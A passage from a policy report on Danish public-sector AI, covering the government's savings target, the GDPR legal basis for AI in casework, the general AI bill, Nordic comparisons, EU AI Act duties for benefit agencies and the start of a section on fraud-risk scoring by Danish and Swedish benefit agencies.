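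Municipalities are merging their basic IT operations, and the government and KL estimate in their agreements that this could save DKK 210–265 million a year. They described the estimate as very uncertain but agreed that the municipalities would keep the money. They have not published a comparable figure for AI or settled who will keep its gains. In the June 2026 agreement, they wrote that the AI projects had considerable potential and that they would discuss in the autumn how to handle the gains.

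### The target under a new government

The government that took office in June 2026, after a general election, kept the target. Its programme promises a "massive" AI effort to free at least 30,000 full-time posts in the public sector, according to Sanganee's *30.000 årsværk* (2026) in the left-wing newspaper Arbejderen. In his headline, Sanganee calls the plan cutbacks with an AI logo. A more favourable column in Computerworld, *Regeringsgrundlaget er ambitiøst på AI* (2026), notes that this is the first Danish government programme with a separate chapter on AI.

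The new government is also continuing three large-scale projects that the previous government agreed on with KL and Danish Regions in December 2025, for roll-out from 2026. These go further towards casework than the Task Force's earlier projects. One automates documentation, such as minutes of conversations with citizens, another provides a digital assistant for citizens and businesses, and the third gives public employees digital assistants and decision support. Benefit caseworkers are obvious potential users because they hold many conversations and write up many files, but it is unclear from the project titles whether benefit agencies will be among the first users.

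In August 2026 parliament's ombudsman, who investigates how authorities treat citizens, asked the ministry responsible for digital affairs for the timetable, current status and early experience of each project (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Storskalaprojekter mv*, 2026). The ombudsman also requested an overview of AI projects that run across the state, including a chatbot called SIT-GPT, and any common guidelines for using AI. The ministry had eight weeks to reply. The request suggests that no complete public overview existed.

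The official documents on the Task Force and its budget give a target, hopes for individual tools and a promise to discuss the gains, but no measured savings. Meanwhile, authorities have begun to include expected savings from AI in their plans. Computerworld's *Region skal frigøre 180 millioner kroner med AI og digital teknologi* (2026) reports that Region Østdanmark, a regional health authority, is supposed to free DKK 180 million through AI and other digital technology, and that critics say it has not documented how. The example comes from health, but the three parties warned about this situation in 2024. Computerworld's *Er bekymret over regeringens store AI-planer* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the trade union DM, which represents many state employees with university degrees, said it feared that politicians would collect the gains before they existed.

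### Safeguards named and missing

The Task Force works under six principles: value creation, cost efficiency, accountability, safety and security, sustainability, and future-proofing. Accountability, the main protection for claimants, requires authorities to use AI ethically, responsibly and transparently, and to protect the fundamental rights of citizens and businesses. The safety and security principle covers misuse, data leaks and cyberattacks. The others mostly concern costs, suppliers, and energy and water use.

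None of the six principles repeats the 2019 rule that AI must never replace human decisions. The Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence describes AI as support for employees, and most of its examples are decision support or simple automation. However, this description of likely uses does not prevent an authority from automating a decision.

The government also helps authorities apply the law, through guidance and a sandbox where public and private organisations can test AI while getting advice on the rules. According to the OECD, the sandbox has a budget of DKK 17 million and deals first with the EU's data protection rules and later with the EU AI Act. The Act is the strongest safeguard the government names, because it is binding. However, the Strategic Approach's examples of high-risk uses leave out decisions on eligibility for benefits, which the Act also covers. The omission has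 no legal effect, but a benefit agency that relied on the strategy could miss the category that matters most to it.

Neither the Task Force's vision nor the digitalisation strategy mentions appeals against decisions made with AI, independent audits of systems, impact assessments or a public algorithm register. Unlike the 2019 strategy, neither mentions benefit fraud. The vision's example of screening for suspicious patterns is a tool that looks for cartels among companies bidding for public contracts, and the digitalisation strategy mentions fraud only in connection with soil and waste samples. Both documents therefore leave out risk scoring of claimants and any safeguards specific to it.

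There are reasons to leave such matters out of a vision paper. It is not a law, and Danish claimants can already appeal or complain to an ombudsman, whatever software an authority uses. But these rights are harder to use when claimants do not know that a model flagged their claim or that a language model wrote the summary their caseworker read.

By 2030, the Task Force wants at least 80% of authorities to use AI where it adds value and no more than 20% to regard unclear or outdated law as a significant barrier. It also wants citizens to find contact with the public sector easier and employees to feel supported, but it sets no number for either. None of its five goals directly measures wrong decisions, false positives or successful appeals, so an authority could contribute fully to the target of 50 million hours while making more mistakes in its cases.

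The Task Force accepts some of this risk, writing that authorities must try things out "even if it involves the risk of mistakes and wrong priorities", and adjust as they learn. That is sensible for a tool that plans driving routes, but in a benefit case the claimant suffers the consequences of a mistake, and the authority will learn from it only if someone checks the decision or the claimant complains. In June 2026 the government and KL agreed to create one general legal basis for authorities to use AI for purposes that include decision support and evaluating a citizen's personal circumstances. Some of the missing safeguards may therefore depend on the conditions that parliament attaches to that law.

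## Denmark's search for a legal basis to use AI in casework

A Danish authority can have clear legal power to decide a case and still lack the power to use AI on it. Several of the signature projects that ended without being put into use ran into this problem, which stems from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and how the Danish data protection authority interprets it.

Danish administrative law is a smaller obstacle. The Public Administration Act sets the same requirements, including a duty to give reasons for the decision, whether a caseworker or a computer handles a case. Parliament's ombudsman has several times criticised authorities whose digital systems led them to break these rules. But Küçüksu and Olsen, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, point out that the ombudsman objected to how the authorities had set up the systems, not to the technology.

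### Why power to decide may not include AI

A series of linked rules determines whether a municipality is allowed to use a model to identify residents who may need rehabilitation.

1. Danish social law obliges the municipality to provide rehabilitation, so it has the power to decide who receives it.
2. The work involves personal data, and Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for any processing of such data. An authority can rely on Article 6(1)(e), which permits processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority.
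3. Under Article 6(3), that basis must lie in EU or national law, and the law must be proportionate to its aim. The municipality therefore has to find a suitable provision.
4. Rehabilitation cases contain health data, and Article 9 prohibits the processing of such data unless an exception applies. The exception for important public interests, Article 9(2)(g), again requires a provision in law, along with specific measures to protect people's rights.
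5. The provision must be clear enough for the processing in question. The data protection authority holds that more intrusive processing needs a clearer provision, and that AI is often intrusive. A provision that is clear enough for a caseworker who reads a file may therefore not be clear enough for a model that scores it.

The EU's Court of Justice supports part of this reasoning. In *Privacy International*, a 2020 case about mass surveillance of communications data, it held that a law permitting such processing must contain clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards, and that these matter even more when the processing is automated. It repeated the requirement in a 2022 case about the Latvian tax authority's much less intrusive request for data on people who had advertised cars online.

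However, the Court has not ruled on whether an authority needs separate permission to use AI when a human makes the decision. Küçüksu and Olsen add that the GDPR is meant to be neutral between technologies. The Danish regulator's demand for an explicit AI provision is therefore its own interpretation, which the Court could still confirm or reject.

Many public authorities have struggled to identify a legal basis for using AI. In a 2023 survey, the data protection authority found that a number of them relied on a legal basis it considered unsuitable, and that a few could not name one. The EU's proposed changes to the GDPR would let AI developers rely more easily on "legitimate interest", but this would not help public authorities much because, as KL notes, that basis is almost entirely closed to them.

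### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR separately prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An authority normally needs a law that specifically authorises such decisions.

The EU Court's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 makes it less certain that a municipality can avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign every decision. SCHUFA is a German credit-rating company that supplies lenders with scores of how likely people are to repay their debts. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned private companies, but Küçüksu and Olsen argue that it also matters for authorities because the GDPR binds both. In their reading, Article 22 can cover decision support if the automated part is decisive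 for the outcome, even when an official genuinely assesses the case.

The Court did not settle how much influence is decisive, and influence is hard to judge from the outside. Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 applications and caseworkers refuse 96 of them. The caseworkers may be rubber-stamping the recommendations, or the recommendations may be good. The agency could test this by giving the same 100 files to a second group of caseworkers without the recommendations. If the second group refuses 95, the model has probably changed little, but if it refuses 60, the model may have changed the outcome for about 36 people. The Court has not prescribed a test like this, but without one an agency has little evidence that its caseworkers are making the decisions themselves.

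People subject to automated decisions also have a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scoring, the Court held that they can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Küçüksu and Olsen think the Danish duty to give reasons already covers much of this.

### The Asta and Copenhagen opinions

The data protection authority set out its view of AI in casework in two opinions. The first, from May 2022, was about Asta, a profiling tool from the company Schultz. Asta estimated the risk that a newly unemployed person on unemployment benefit would remain in contact with the job centre for a long time.

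The authority concluded that municipalities needed a provision in national law before they could use Asta. It pointed to the Active Employment Act, which lets the employment minister set rules for a nationwide digital tool for job centres and unemployment insurance funds. The minister had used this power to authorise a similar tool, a profiling system developed by the state's labour market agency. That permission did not cover Asta, and Schultz withdrew Asta.

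The two tools had much the same purpose but different legal positions, because a minister had authorised only one of them. The opinion also left open whether a provision must name the individual system or only the task that AI may support, and whether it must describe the type of AI.

The second opinion, from November 2023, concerned Copenhagen's model for finding people who need rehabilitation or training to maintain their abilities. The authority gave several reasons why the municipality could not use the model, although it could develop it:

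- The model would process large amounts of personal data, including health data.
- The people concerned were vulnerable, and they could not necessarily foresee that an AI system would assess their needs.
- AI systems can learn, find connections and draw conclusions "far beyond" what a human caseworker could manage.
- The two provisions of the Social Services Act that the municipality relied on only oblige it in general terms to carry out certain tasks. Neither they nor their preparatory works describe how far it may process personal data to do so.

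Küçüksu and Olsen agree that AI casework differs from human casework, but they doubt that it is always more intrusive. In their view, the authority made a general statement about AI when it should have examined the specific system. It did not explain in its opinion which data the model would use, how the model would process them or how the municipality would protect them from misuse. As far as they can see, the authority also did not find that any of the data were irrelevant. The municipality could lawfully have processed the same information by hand, so the only problem was the use of AI.

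The objection is strongest for modest tools. A program that finds a diagnosis in a long file does nothing a caseworker couldn't do, and it is hard to see why it should need the same permission as a model that predicts someone's health. But the Copenhagen opinion rests partly on details of the project, which uses health data, involves a vulnerable group and makes a prediction that people may not expect. Those details would justify caution even without the remark about what AI can do.

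The opinion has practical effects well beyond Copenhagen. Danish social and health legislation does not usually specify how officials should process a case, because the Public Administration Act covers that. If a provision must address AI before an authority can use AI under it, very few existing provisions qualify. According to Küçüksu and Olsen, several municipalities shut down their AI systems, whatever the purpose, because they feared breaking the rules.

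### Laws for one task at a time

Ministries responded by writing new provisions for individual tools and fields. The student-grant law is the narrowest example. The agency that pays student grants wanted to use AI to help assess applications for a supplement for students with a lasting physical or mental disability. It asked the data protection authority, which replied that this would need "a relatively clear" basis in national law. A new section 39a allows the minister for education and research to set rules on the use of AI to support the agency's casework.

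The Danish Working Environment Authority, which inspects workplaces, got permission to use AI without a new law. In June 2025 the employment ministry issued an order on the authority's use of AI, relying on an existing power to regulate how the authority handles data. The explanatory notes to the 2019 bill that introduced this power explicitly discuss machine learning. The drafters thought using it would meet the proportionality requirement if the authority limited access to the data and used the model only as far as necessary. They wrote this before the Asta and Copenhagen opinions, and Küçüksu and Olsen find no sign that the drafters considered AI a problem in itself.

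The employment rules of 1 February 2026 go much further. They grew out of a political agreement to reform employment services, and they cover job-related work with people under several laws, including those on sickness benefit, social assistance and the integration of immigrants. KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation for municipalities, lists what they may now do with AI:

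| Use of AI in employment cases | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Summaries of a person's case | Yes |
| Case notes | Yes |
| Profiling | Yes |
| Recommending or suggesting measures | Yes |
| Developing and training models on personal data | Yes |
| Decisions based solely on automated processing | No |

Each municipality can choose its own tools. This removes the difficulty in the Asta case, where the permission covered one product, so a municipality could presumably now use a tool like Asta. The municipality would still have to comply with the GDPR and the Public Administration Act, which means limiting the data it uses, writing an impact assessment if the risk is high, and assessing each case individually.

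Municipalities must also tell people that they use AI to process their data. According to KL, they can do this by referring to a privacy policy that describes the use of AI. This is a weak safeguard for someone in a job centre, because a general policy can show that the municipality uses profiling, but not that a model has rated this particular person as likely to be unemployed for a long time, or that the rating led to the measures their caseworker proposed.

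The labour market agency sent out the draft order on 10 December 2025 and set a deadline of 5 January for comments, according to KL (2026). This gave the association less than four weeks to respond, including Christmas. The order took effect four weeks after the deadline.

The next proposal concerned elderly care. *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven*, a draft bill from the ministry for elderly affairs (Ældreministeriet), would let the minister set rules on AI "or similar digital solutions" where they are necessary for a task under the Elderly Care Act. The Data Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, began its December 2025 comments on the draft by pointing out that the ministry had left it off the consultation list (Dataetisk Råd, 2025).

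Writing laws this way lets lawmakers consider one use at a time. But Küçüksu and Olsen argue that it is unsustainable, because it takes up parliament's time whenever an authority wants a new system. A law for each sector would be quicker but could leave gaps. A caseworker often applies two laws to the same person, and only one of them might permit AI. A municipality that buys a system for all its departments could find that half of them are not allowed to use it.

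### The general bill

The Danish government now wants one law to cover the whole public sector. Its digital agency sent out a draft on 12 February 2026, but all pending legislation lapsed when Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called an election 12 days later, Computerworld's *Længe ventet lovforslag klar* (2026) reports. The agency published a new draft on 14 September and took comments until 12 October, according to its consultation notice, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026). It invited comments from groups including trade unions, IT suppliers and ATP, which runs Udbetaling Danmark.

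The government presented the bill, L 99, on 11 November. Parliament scheduled the first reading for 3 December. The bill must then pass through committee and a second reading before the final vote. Computerworld's *Lovforslag klar* (2026) gave no date for that vote.

The main provision would give public authorities a general legal basis to develop and use AI when they process personal data as part of their work. They would no longer have to find permission in each sector's laws. This could give Copenhagen's rehabilitation model the explicit legal basis that the data protection authority found it lacked.

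The most detailed criticism concerns the February draft. The Danish society of general practitioners (DSAM) supports a general legal basis in its *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), but objects that the draft left the main safeguards to ministers. Ministers would decide, without needing a vote in Parliament, which protective measures apply when an authority processes sensitive data (section 3(2)). They could also make exceptions, again without a vote, to people's rights under the GDPR, including the right to see their data and have it deleted (section 4).

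This arrangement could be legally as well as democratically weak. The EU Court requires clear and precise rules, but the February draft would have covered everything from routine administration to analysis of health records in the same general terms. An authority might therefore still need a ministerial order to be confident that an intrusive use was lawful. Denmark would then be back to making rules field by field, though ministers can issue orders faster than parliament can pass laws.

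DSAM also doubted that section 4 met the GDPR's conditions. Article 23 allows exceptions to people's rights only through "legislative measures", which must contain certain provisions "at least, where relevant". The drafters kept "where relevant" but dropped "at least". Section 4 also did not list Article 22 among the rights that ministers could restrict, but the explanatory notes did. The inconsistency matters to benefit claimants because Article 22 is their main protection against fully automated decisions.

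The draft defined decision support as recommendations that a person uses in a professional assessment, without the system making the decision. The drafters acknowledged in the notes that employees may give a system's recommendation more weight than their own judgement, and that the line between decision support and an automated decision is still unsettled. The GPs' society wanted them to add requirements to ensure a real human assessment, especially when staff are short of time.

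It also proposed that whenever AI supports a decision, authorities automatically log the data the model had access to, its output and the version in use. Developers often adjust a model after release, and without such a log nobody may be able to reconstruct what it recommended at the time. Doctors made the proposal, but the log would be equally useful to a claimant who appeals against a refused benefit months later, when the agency may have replaced the model.

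Some of these details may have changed in the new draft, and the data protection authority said it would look closely at how it differed from the February version, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*. Human control remained contentious. David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of the consultancy Mimer Cybersecurity, criticised the September draft for not setting clear enough requirements for keeping people in control, and warned that it invited unlawful practice (Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026)).

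The social workers' union was less hostile. Its deputy chair, Marie Vithen, sees opportunities for AI to help its members with anything from paperwork to advice on the next step in a case. But in Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026), she also warned about the consequences of the bill and discussed the time, skills and professional judgement caseworkers will need when they use AI. Her concern about time is relevant to the government's target of 30,000 full-time posts, because if a municipality removes the hours that a tool saves, its caseworkers may have too few left to check the tool's output.

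The government's main argument for the bill is that authorities need to know what they may do with personal data, for example when they train a model. This addresses the problem of municipalities that paid for pilots they could not use, but not critics' demands for firmer rules on human control. Research by Romeo and Conti, which Küçüksu and Olsen cite, suggests that such rules could include training staff to understand how a system works, having the system offer several options instead of a single recommendation, and arranging for someone else to verify the results.

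Küçüksu and Olsen also favour a general law, but want it to list prohibited uses and set conditions for those that need special safeguards. Under their proposal, ministers could add detailed rules after consulting one another through a coordinating committee. They think the EU AI Act limits how far Denmark can restrict AI beyond the EU's own rules, though Denmark can still specify how authorities should meet their duties. The Danish Institute for Human Rights has also called for national rules to protect people's rights when authorities use algorithmic models, in a text attached to an answer that Digitaliseringsministeriet gave parliament in 2023–24.

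A good law would not make every project succeed. Küçüksu and Olsen mention a tool for assessing applications for cleaning help that failed for lack of data, and another in Horsens municipality that made too many errors when checking for benefit fraud.

### Automated decisions in Norway and Finland

Danish lawmakers have concentrated on Articles 6 and 9 and on AI that supports a caseworker, while Norway and Finland have used administrative law mainly to settle when an authority may let a computer decide a case.

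The Norwegian government proposed a new Public Administration Act in April 2025. Section 11 permits authorities to automate casework, including decisions, as long as they meet the requirements that apply to any other case. They may not automate a decision if the law it is based on does not allow it, and they need specific authority for decisions that fall under Article 22. The government can give that authority by regulation for a whole field, without returning to parliament.

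The section does not mention AI because its drafters wanted wording that would not depend on the technology. They also said that the general permission restates existing law rather than extending it. Norwegian authorities therefore start by assuming they may use AI to support casework, while Danish authorities have had to look for a provision that allows it.

Before the Norwegian government opens a field to automated decisions, it is supposed to consider how intrusive they are and whether people need extra protection. It must also check that the underlying rules are precise enough to automate and, if they are not, clarify them under a different power. NIM's *Høring* (2025), a submission from Norway's human rights institution, shows that the justice ministry was still collecting views on a regulation about automated casework in October 2025. Much of the protection will depend on what ministers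 put into such regulations, and the GPs object to the Danish draft for the same reason.

Finland wrote more of the limits into law. Under section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate only simple cases that require no discretion, and only with rule-based software. Machine learning may support a human decision but not replace it. The authority must document that its system is lawful and check the quality of decisions when making them and when carrying them out. An official must sign the documents on which the automated decisions are based, and the authority remains legally responsible for the result.

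| | AI as decision support | Fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, employment rules of 2026 | Permitted, including profiling | Prohibited |
| Norway, section 11 | Permitted if ordinary casework requirements are met | Specific authority needed where Article 22 applies |
| Finland, section 53e | Not regulated by this section | Rule-based software only, in cases without discretion |

The Finnish restriction makes decisions easier to explain because each step in the software corresponds to a condition in the law. But the line between the technologies is becoming harder to draw, as some newer systems combine hand-written rules with a language model. Küçüksu and Olsen find the Finnish distinction attractive, but they see this overlap as a reason to keep Danish legislation neutral between technologies.

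A legal provision like Finland's would suit the rule-based systems that Udbetaling Danmark already uses. It would be little help to a municipality that wants to use Copenhagen's rehabilitation model, because that model supports a caseworker and the Finnish provision does not cover decision support.

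## What the EU AI Act requires of welfare agencies

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. It does not give benefit agencies a legal basis for processing personal data. An agency that already has a legal basis must also check whether the Act prohibits its tool, imposes requirements on it or does neither.

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a tool, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the tool. A benefit agency is usually a deployer, but it also becomes a provider if it builds a tool for its own use or substantially changes one it has bought.

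### AI systems and ordinary software

Under the Act, an AI system has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. The word "infers" is important because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged.

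*Implementering af AI-forordningen*, a presentation from Denmark's digital agency (Vinther, 2025), notes that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude spreadsheets, databases and more "traditional" statistical models from the definition of AI. The last exclusion is vague. A fraud model trained on past cases seems to meet the definition, but an agency could argue that a simple regression is traditional statistics.

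Much existing welfare automation therefore falls outside the Act, however much harm it can do. The Act would probably not have covered the averaging formula in Australia's Robodebt scheme. One argument for this exclusion is that a claimant or a court can read and challenge a written rule, but they can do so only if the agency discloses it.

### Prohibited social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

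1. It evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
2. The resulting score leads to worse treatment for some of them.
3. That treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

The Commission applied this test to welfare in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. In one example, an agency estimates the likelihood of fraud among recipients of household allowances. The agency may not base the score on characteristics with no apparent relevance to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. It may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit, because checking that payments are correct is a legitimate aim.

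Whether an agency can score claimants for fraud under the Act depends on which data it uses and what follows from a high score. The difficult cases involve data that are relevant to a claim but may also reveal other traits of the claimant. Household composition, for example, matters to a single parent's allowance but may be correlated with ethnic origin. Amnesty International has argued that Danish fraud control may amount to social scoring.

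### The high-risk category

Point 5(a) of the Act's Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. An agency may use such a system only if both the agency and the system's provider meet the duties the Act sets.

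The European Commission explains how it reads this provision in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were still a draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The draft covers unemployment, sickness, family and housing benefits, pensions, minimum income, and services such as childcare and job training. It leaves out tax remission.

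A tool is still high-risk if a caseworker makes the final decision, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR the amount of human influence matters. The high-risk category includes systems that recommend a refusal and systems that flag applications for suspected fraud before a caseworker takes over. The European Commission reasons that a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Annex III is more lenient towards banks, because it exempts software that detects financial fraud from the credit-scoring category, while point 5(a) has no such exemption for benefit fraud.

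A tool that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside point 5(a), provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. Copenhagen's rehabilitation model might fall outside point 5(a), even though the Danish data protection authority considered it too intrusive to use without a clearer law. If the municipality used the model to decide who got help first, it would probably be high-risk, like software that allocates scarce home-care hours.

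### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III if it is intended only for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improving the result of finished human work, such as making the text of a decision clearer;
- finding patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
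- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendment shortened the registration form.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or likely behaviour. The exceptions are meant for tools that do not materially influence a decision, but an evaluation of the claimant is often a large part of the decision. This rule affects only systems that Annex III already covers, so profiling alone does not make a system high-risk.

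Suppose an agency has one tool that scores sickness-benefit claims for fraud, another that uses a language model to summarise medical reports, and a third that calculates payments from a formula in the law.

| | Fraud score | Case summariser | Benefit calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes, trained on past cases | Yes | No, people wrote every rule |
| Prohibited? | Not if the data are relevant and the treatment proportionate | No | Act does not apply |
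| Covered by point 5(a)? | Yes | Yes | Act does not apply |
| Exception? | No, it profiles claimants | Yes, if it only summarises and the caseworker checks the reports | Not needed |
| Result | High-risk | Exempt, but the provider must register it | Outside the Act |

Small changes to a system can alter its classification. The summariser loses its exception if it adds that a claimant's account seems unreliable, because it is then evaluating the person. It also loses the exception if its summaries feed the fraud score, because the European Commission treats linked components as a single system when their joint output influences a decision. The calculator would become a high-risk AI system if the agency added a trained model to estimate missing income.

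The summariser's exception also depends on the caseworker reviewing the relevant information in the original reports, which limits the time the tool can save. If reading the reports takes 20 minutes, reading the summary takes three and checking it against the reports takes another 12, the agency saves five minutes instead of the 17 it would save without the check. An agency with a savings target will be tempted to shorten the check, even though the exception depends on it.

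### The duties and what claimants gain

Of the three tools, only the fraud score triggers the full set of duties. The provider must manage risks, test accuracy and write technical documentation. The deployer's duties, which Vinther describes as mainly organisational, affect the claimant more directly.

| Duty | What the agency must do | What a claimant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Assign competent, trained staff with authority over the tool's use | Someone who can reject a bad score, if they have time |
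| Input data | Make sure any data it controls are relevant and representative | Fewer errors from outdated or one-sided data |
| Logs | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | Evidence for an appeal, if the logs still exist |
| Notice | Tell people that it uses the tool in decisions about them | A reason to ask questions |
| Article 27 impact assessment | Assess risks to fundamental rights before first use | Indirect protection, and a public summary |
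| Registration | Record its use of the system in the EU database | A way to find out which tools the agency uses |
| Article 86 explanation | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Possible grounds for an appeal |

The impact assessment must identify who may suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The 2026 amendment lets agencies avoid duplicate work by reusing parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires. An agency that copies too much, however, may focus on data security and give too little attention to other harms, such as families losing their payments.

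*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities may require more thorough checks. The provider's duties, by contrast, are fully harmonised across the EU. If this is right, Denmark has more freedom to regulate how its agencies use AI than to regulate the products they buy.

Another change in 2026 makes it easier to compare false positive rates between ethnic groups. The new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data would not be enough. It does not require deployers to make the comparison.

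According to the European Commission's *Article 86* web page, which has the amended text, the right to an explanation covers only decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only when the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation. For benefit claimants, it will therefore be useful mainly when a caseworker makes the decision with help from a score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge the decision effectively.

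Many people wrongly flagged by a fraud score would probably get no explanation under Article 86. If a caseworker checks a claim and closes the file without changing the payment, there is no harmful decision to explain. The agency may still have to give notice, but a general notice would not reveal that the claimant had been flagged. If the agency suspends payment during the check, the claimant has a much stronger case for an explanation.

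### The postponement

The high-risk duties for welfare systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them by 16 months.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Most of the Act's other rules, including Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
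| High-risk duties for new welfare systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The amendment postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86, which depends on them. It is therefore doubtful whether a claimant can rely on the Article 86 right before December 2027.

A high-risk system that enters service before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council also extended this grace period to later copies of the same model. A municipality could buy a tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided another customer had the same model before the cut-off and the design had not changed. The ban on social scoring has no grace period of this kind.

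Danish employment rules have allowed municipalities to profile jobseekers since February 2026. A municipality that introduces a profiling tool in 2027 could run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though the GDPR and Danish administrative law would still apply. This grace period gives agencies an incentive to launch tools early and avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would make them fairer.

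The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were behind schedule. They argued that enforcing the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

Critics feared that people would go without protection in the meantime. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and other groups urged the Commission to abandon the plans. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might have no recourse and might never know about the decision. The first claim is overstated, since people still have rights under the GDPR and anti-discrimination law. The second is stronger, because the amendment postponed the duty to give notice.

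The lack of technical standards is a good reason to delay tests of accuracy and robustness, but a benefit agency does not need them to tell claimants that it uses a fraud score. Legislators could have kept the original date for notice and impact assessments while giving providers more time.

### Supervision in Denmark

Denmark planned to set up supervision through two laws. The first, which parliament passed in May 2025, covers the AI Act's prohibited practices and divides supervision among the government's digital agency, the data protection authority and the Danish Court Administration. The second was to cover the rest of the Act, including penalties, a complaints portal and the registration of AI systems.

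The second bill, separate from L 99, lapsed because of the March 2026 election. In August the ministry responsible for digital affairs said it was still working on appointing supervisors and expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The 2025 law had already appointed supervisors for the prohibitions, so the newspaper's statement that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor was correct for the transparency rules that had just taken effect but not for the prohibitions.

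A claimant who suspects social scoring can therefore complain to an authority. On the transparency rules, however, Johan Busse, chair of the Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Benefit claimants will face the same problem with high-risk systems if Denmark has not appointed a supervisor by December 2027. Human rights and equality bodies would also have difficulty getting documents, because the 2026 amendment requires them to make their requests under the Act through the supervisor.

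The municipalities' association, KL, wants the digital agency to supervise all municipal use of AI. In its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), KL objected that the draft of the second bill did not settle who would supervise Annex III systems, including those that affect access to public benefits. It argued that a single supervisor would interpret the rules consistently, and it wanted guidance on how to succeed with AI lawfully rather than on what to avoid. It also asked the state to compensate municipalities for the extra work. KL's choice of supervisor raises a question about independence, because the digital agency also drafted the bill that would make it easier for authorities to use AI.

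## Fraud-risk scoring by the Danish and Swedish benefit agencies

Udbetaling Danmark and Försäkringskassan, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, were both using machine learning to look for incorrect benefit payments years before the EU AI Act. In November 2024, critics published investigations of both agencies. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes how several of the Danish models work but has no figures on whom they flag. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published such figures for one Swedish model but could not explain how it calculates its scores.

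### How Udbetaling Danmark selects cases

Udbetaling Danmark pays out about DKK 260 billion a year in pensions, child benefits and other support. Since 2015 it has had a Joint Data Unit, which looks for fraud and error on behalf of the municipalities as well. Its administrator, ATP, oversees the development of the models and has used the IT company NNIT for some of them. Amnesty's report and a statement from the agency's board, Udbetaling Danmark (2024), together show how a case begins:

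1. The unit combines data from nine registers at five public authorities with data from the agency's own case systems. The registers cover addresses, family relationships, citizenship, housing, income and tax, among other things. WIRED reports that the unit's access had tripled from three state databases.
2. Software removes everyone whom a particular check is not meant to cover, which is usually the great majority of recipients.
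3. Models and search criteria rank the rest by how much their circumstances seem to need explaining. The result is an *undringsliste*, or "wonder list".
4. Staff at Udbetaling Danmark or a municipality investigate people on the list, ask for their side and make any decision.

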